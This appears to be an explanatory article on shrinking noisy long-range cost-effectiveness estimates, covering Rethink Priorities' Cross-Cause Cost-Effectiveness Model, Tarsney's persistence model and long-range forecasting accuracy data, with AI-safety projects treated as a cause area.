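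The prior mean has a similar influence on very long totals. As the weight on the signal falls, the posterior expected value approaches the prior mean, which Bernard sets to zero. If the prior mean were instead one millionth of the yearly signal, no trial could detect the difference, but over a billion years it would add about 1,000 units and nearly double the total in the preferred case. A prior mean equally far below zero would cancel almost all of that total.

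Changing the shape of the distributions could move the result in either direction. Grilo pointed out that if the prior and the signal were both log-normal, the formula would apply to their logarithms, and Bernard agreed. A weight of 10% would then shrink large claims much more. If a signal were a million (10⁶) times the prior median, the posterior median would be only about four (10^0.6) times the prior median, because the weight multiplies the exponent. A log-normal distribution also cannot represent actions that do harm.

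If only the prior has fat tails, a very large signal is discounted less, because it is more likely to come from a very large effect than from a very large error. Bernard notes that the outcome would also depend on whether the prior has a fat tail for harms as well as benefits.

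## What the result means for longtermist and AI-safety estimates

Bernard wrote his post for Rethink Priorities with its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM) in mind, which the organization was about to release. The CCM is software that compares spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and some of its long-run figures depend on projections several billion years ahead. Bernard advises readers to treat the CCM's results as signals, and to give the long-run ones less weight than the short-run ones when they form an overall view. He doesn't tell them to multiply the results by any particular figure from his table.

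### How the CCM values an AI-safety project

Rethink Priorities (2023) released the first version soon afterwards, with an overview by Derek Shiller. Users enter a range for each uncertain input. The program draws 150,000 combinations of values from these ranges, calculates a result for each, and reports how many disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or death) a project prevents per $1,000.

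For an existential-risk project, each run also randomly determines whether a catastrophe happens. In most runs the project makes no difference, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one came anyway. In a few runs the project prevents extinction and gets credit for all the years of human life that follow. In others it backfires and causes extinction. The default settings give AI projects a nontrivial chance of backfiring in this way.

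The project changes the risk for only a few decades, but its benefits can last much longer. By default, the model counts benefits for 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. If users extend that period, humans in the model eventually spread through space at a constant speed, and a project's value depends mostly on how fast humans spread and how long they last. With a long future, 150,000 runs are too few to determine even whether the average effect is positive or negative. The developers needed billions of runs.

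One default AI project reduces existential risk by between 0.000001 and 0.000055. A much larger one costs at least $8 billion and has a 3% chance of success. One commenter took this to mean that it would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. The developers could not agree on the default values and told users to trust them very little.

At the default cutoff, Bernard's weights would cut the value of a constant benefit over 1,000 years to about 18% of its unweighted total, a reduction by a factor of about six. That is small compared with the range for the smaller AI project, which already spans a factor of 55. But if a user extends the period to a million years, the same weights leave only 0.06% of the total.

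The ranges cover uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the developers chose the wrong inputs or combined them wrongly. For example, the program draws each input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, reducing existential risk could have a hugely negative expected value. Bernard suspects this kind of error is the main source of uncertainty in speculative long-run estimates. Nobody can check a model of space settlement against results the way he checked the trial forecasts, so the noise in the CCM's long-run figures is probably larger than his data suggest.

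### Counting a belief twice

Many of the CCM's inputs are the user's own beliefs, so Bernard warns that someone who combines its output with a prior may count the prior twice. He suggests giving such output less weight than his analysis implies. Whether this is good advice depends on how the user's beliefs entered the model.

Suppose a user believes that an AI project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and enters that figure in the CCM, which converts it into years of healthy life. The result adds no evidence that the chance really is 1 in 100,000, so Bernard's advice is right in this case. But if the user had reached that figure by lowering a published estimate out of scepticism, the output would already be adjusted, like GiveWell's figures, and shrinking it again would be a mistake.

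Users can avoid both errors by keeping the raw evidence separate from the prior and adjusting once, either in the inputs or in the final figure. In its overview, Rethink Priorities asks users to combine the results with other evidence but gives no formula for doing so.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a model forecasts 1 unit of benefit a year for 10,000 years from an AI-safety project, and 15 units a year for 30 years from a health programme. Bernard's preferred weight is about 0.67 at year 30 and just under 0.06 at year 1,000.

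| Years from now | AI project, raw | AI project, after shrinkage | Health programme, raw | Health programme, after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 30 | 24.5 | 450 | 367 |
| 30 to 1,000 | 970 | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 317 | 450 | 367 |

On the raw figures, the AI project is 22 times as good as the health programme, but after shrinkage the health programme is slightly better. This new ranking is easily reversed. If the AI project's benefits lasted a billion years, its total after shrinkage would be 1,034, nearly three times that of the health programme.

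Another way to limit the influence of the far future is to ignore everything after a certain date. Laura Duffy did this in another post in the CURVE sequence by counting only the next few generations. According to JKM's summary, with that cutoff, reducing existential risk may not be orders of magnitude better than the best opportunities in other causes, especially for a risk-averse donor.

A cutoff of this kind discounts the distant future more than Bernard does. In the example, a cutoff at 100 years would leave the AI project with only the 100 units from the first century. Bernard's weights give it 60 units from the first century and 257 from later years. A donor who accepts his curve could still find that most of the project's value comes after the generations that Duffy counts.

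The near-term part can matter a good deal on its own, since a catastrophe would also kill people alive today. With the CCM's default settings for natural disasters and pandemics, much of the value over the next 1,000 years comes from preventing disasters too small to cause extinction.

### Effects that last

Longtermists often aim at effects that the development trials didn't test, such as preventing extinction or influencing which values a powerful AI system makes permanent. Both involve an *attractor state*, a condition of the world that tends to last a very long time once entered. Nobody knows before the critical event which state the world will end up in, but the thousand years after it may be easier to predict than the fifty years before it. Webb thinks his own model, in which noise keeps growing with time, describes such cases poorly.

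If the noise stopped growing after 50 years, the weight would stay at about 0.55, and the AI project in the example would keep about 5,560 of its 10,000 units instead of 317.

Bernard anticipates the objection and replies that an existential-risk project makes a world without a catastrophe slightly more likely. The difference in value between that world and one with a catastrophe is still a stream of yearly benefits, which is what the model describes. He also argues that the parameters of a model built around lasting states would be much harder to estimate from data. Even without such states, he thinks his approach would be useful for forecasts of the inputs to AI risk, such as computing power, spending and benchmark scores.

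There is little reason to expect the noise in the yearly benefits of preventing extinction to grow at the same rate as it does for cash grants and deworming pills. Writing the value of preventing extinction as a stream of yearly benefits doesn't determine how fast the noise in that stream grows.

The formula treats each year separately, which is also a bigger problem here. A donor who learned for certain that a project had prevented extinction in 2050 should greatly raise their estimate of its benefits in 3000, since people can be alive then only if humanity survived 2050. Webb's formula would leave that estimate unchanged, so it omits the main reason for thinking that preventing extinction has lasting value.

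The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, connects the years. His model starts 1,000 years from now and allows for later events that cancel the effect of a project. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilization that the project saved. Or a new intelligent species might have evolved to replace humans if they had died out, so that saving them made less difference in the end. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), and the project's expected value is:

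expected value = p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the project raises the chance that humanity survives the first 1,000 years, and v(t) is the yearly value of having a civilization at time t.

Tarsney compares $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with $1 million spent on public health, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. He sets p deliberately low by supposing that all human labour over the next 1,000 years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 in 100 trillion.

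With these figures, the better choice depends on r and on whether humanity settles space:

- If people stay on Earth, reducing existential risk is better only if r is below 0.000000012 a year, or one cancelling event every 83 million years.
- If they spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, r has to be below only 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

The first threshold looks very demanding largely because the inputs are cautious. If p were 1 in 10 billion and a future civilization on Earth produced a hundred times as much value as today's, r could be as high as 0.006, or about one event every 170 years.

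Tarsney discounts effects less than Bernard does for roughly the first 50,000 years. With r at 0.000135, an effect has a 26% chance of surviving the first 10,000 years of Tarsney's model, while Bernard's weight at that point would be about 0.6%. After roughly 50,000 years, Tarsney's weight drops below Bernard's because it falls exponentially.

Uncertainty about r favours longtermism. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. That alone makes reducing existential risk 47 times as good as public health in Tarsney's comparison. He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who maximize expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities. But he is uneasy that the advantage might depend on a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

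### Where the shrinkage belongs

The two models deal with different kinds of uncertainty, so a donor could use both. The estimate of p is a forecast of what a project will achieve fairly soon, and it is extremely noisy. The figures Tarsney cites for $1 million range from his own 2 in 100 trillion to 1 in 10 million, a factor of five million. It would make sense to shrink that estimate once, according to the quality of the evidence, and then use r for how long a success lasts. Benefits in the year 3000 would not need a further discount for being hard to forecast, beyond r and the uncertainty about how valuable civilization will be by then.

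This combination does not necessarily favour AI safety. It removes most of the penalty for distance in time, but raises the question of how much anyone knows about p. Bernard's trials are little help with this, because the researchers could measure each treatment's effect directly, whereas nobody can observe how much a grant changed the probability of extinction.

The rate r also depends on the project. JKM wants researchers to look for interventions that are both persistent and contingent, meaning that the effect lasts and nobody else would have brought it about soon afterwards. Extinction is about as persistent as a state can be, but survival is less persistent because humanity could escape one catastrophe and die out in the next. JKM therefore suggests looking for choices between two lasting states. One example is which country first develops artificial general intelligence, if that fixes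 the world's values for good. Another is how well artificial minds fare, if they spread quickly and are hard to change afterwards. JKM calls these ideas very speculative and notes that better values would achieve little if extinction followed anyway.

Tarsney expects efforts to change values or institutions to have a higher r than efforts to prevent extinction, since later generations can undo a reform or achieve it themselves. JKM's examples avoid this problem only if advanced AI makes such changes much harder to reverse than they have been so far. The CCM can't help settle this, because its developers chose not to model changes in the long-run course of civilization other than extinction.

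### Do the trial results carry over?

JKM also doubts how far results from development trials apply to other interventions. Bernard acknowledges the problem and suggests repeating the analysis with forecasts more relevant to existential risk. He has since written about the subject with Eva Vivalt in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in the open-access collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

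Suitable data are scarce. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, past forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely included numerical confidence levels.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores a small set of forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and other well-educated forecasters estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated which national borders would change. The table compares the specialists' Brier scores (mean squared errors for yes-or-no questions) with the scores from always predicting the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happened.

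| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Nuclear weapons: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists' errors grew with the horizon, but so did those of the base-rate prediction, because more countries change over 25 years than over five. A fairer measure is the share of the base-rate error that the specialists eliminated. On nuclear weapons, this was about two thirds at ten years and half at 25. On borders, it was about a third at ten years and an eighth at 25, and non-specialists did just as well.

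These shares are the nearest equivalent to Bernard's weight on the signal, which is 0.86 at ten years and 0.71 at 25. His weights look high for world politics, even though Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. The comparison is rough, partly because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The shares also somewhat understate the forecasters' skill, because nobody could have known the base rates in advance.

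The subject of a forecast mattered at least as much as its time horizon. Specialists removed a larger share of the error in forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead than in forecasts about borders five years ahead. A single noise curve is therefore unlikely to fit health, politics and AI.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are even harder to evaluate. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave lower estimates than the others for the next ten years (5% against 13%), and so far they have been more accurate. For the next 100 years the two groups nearly agreed, at 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help anyone choose between those estimates. A single nuclear attack before 2022 would have made the specialists the less accurate group. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are difficult to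 evaluate for the same reason. After years without one, we can't tell whether a forecaster who gave a low estimate was right or underestimated a high risk and was lucky.
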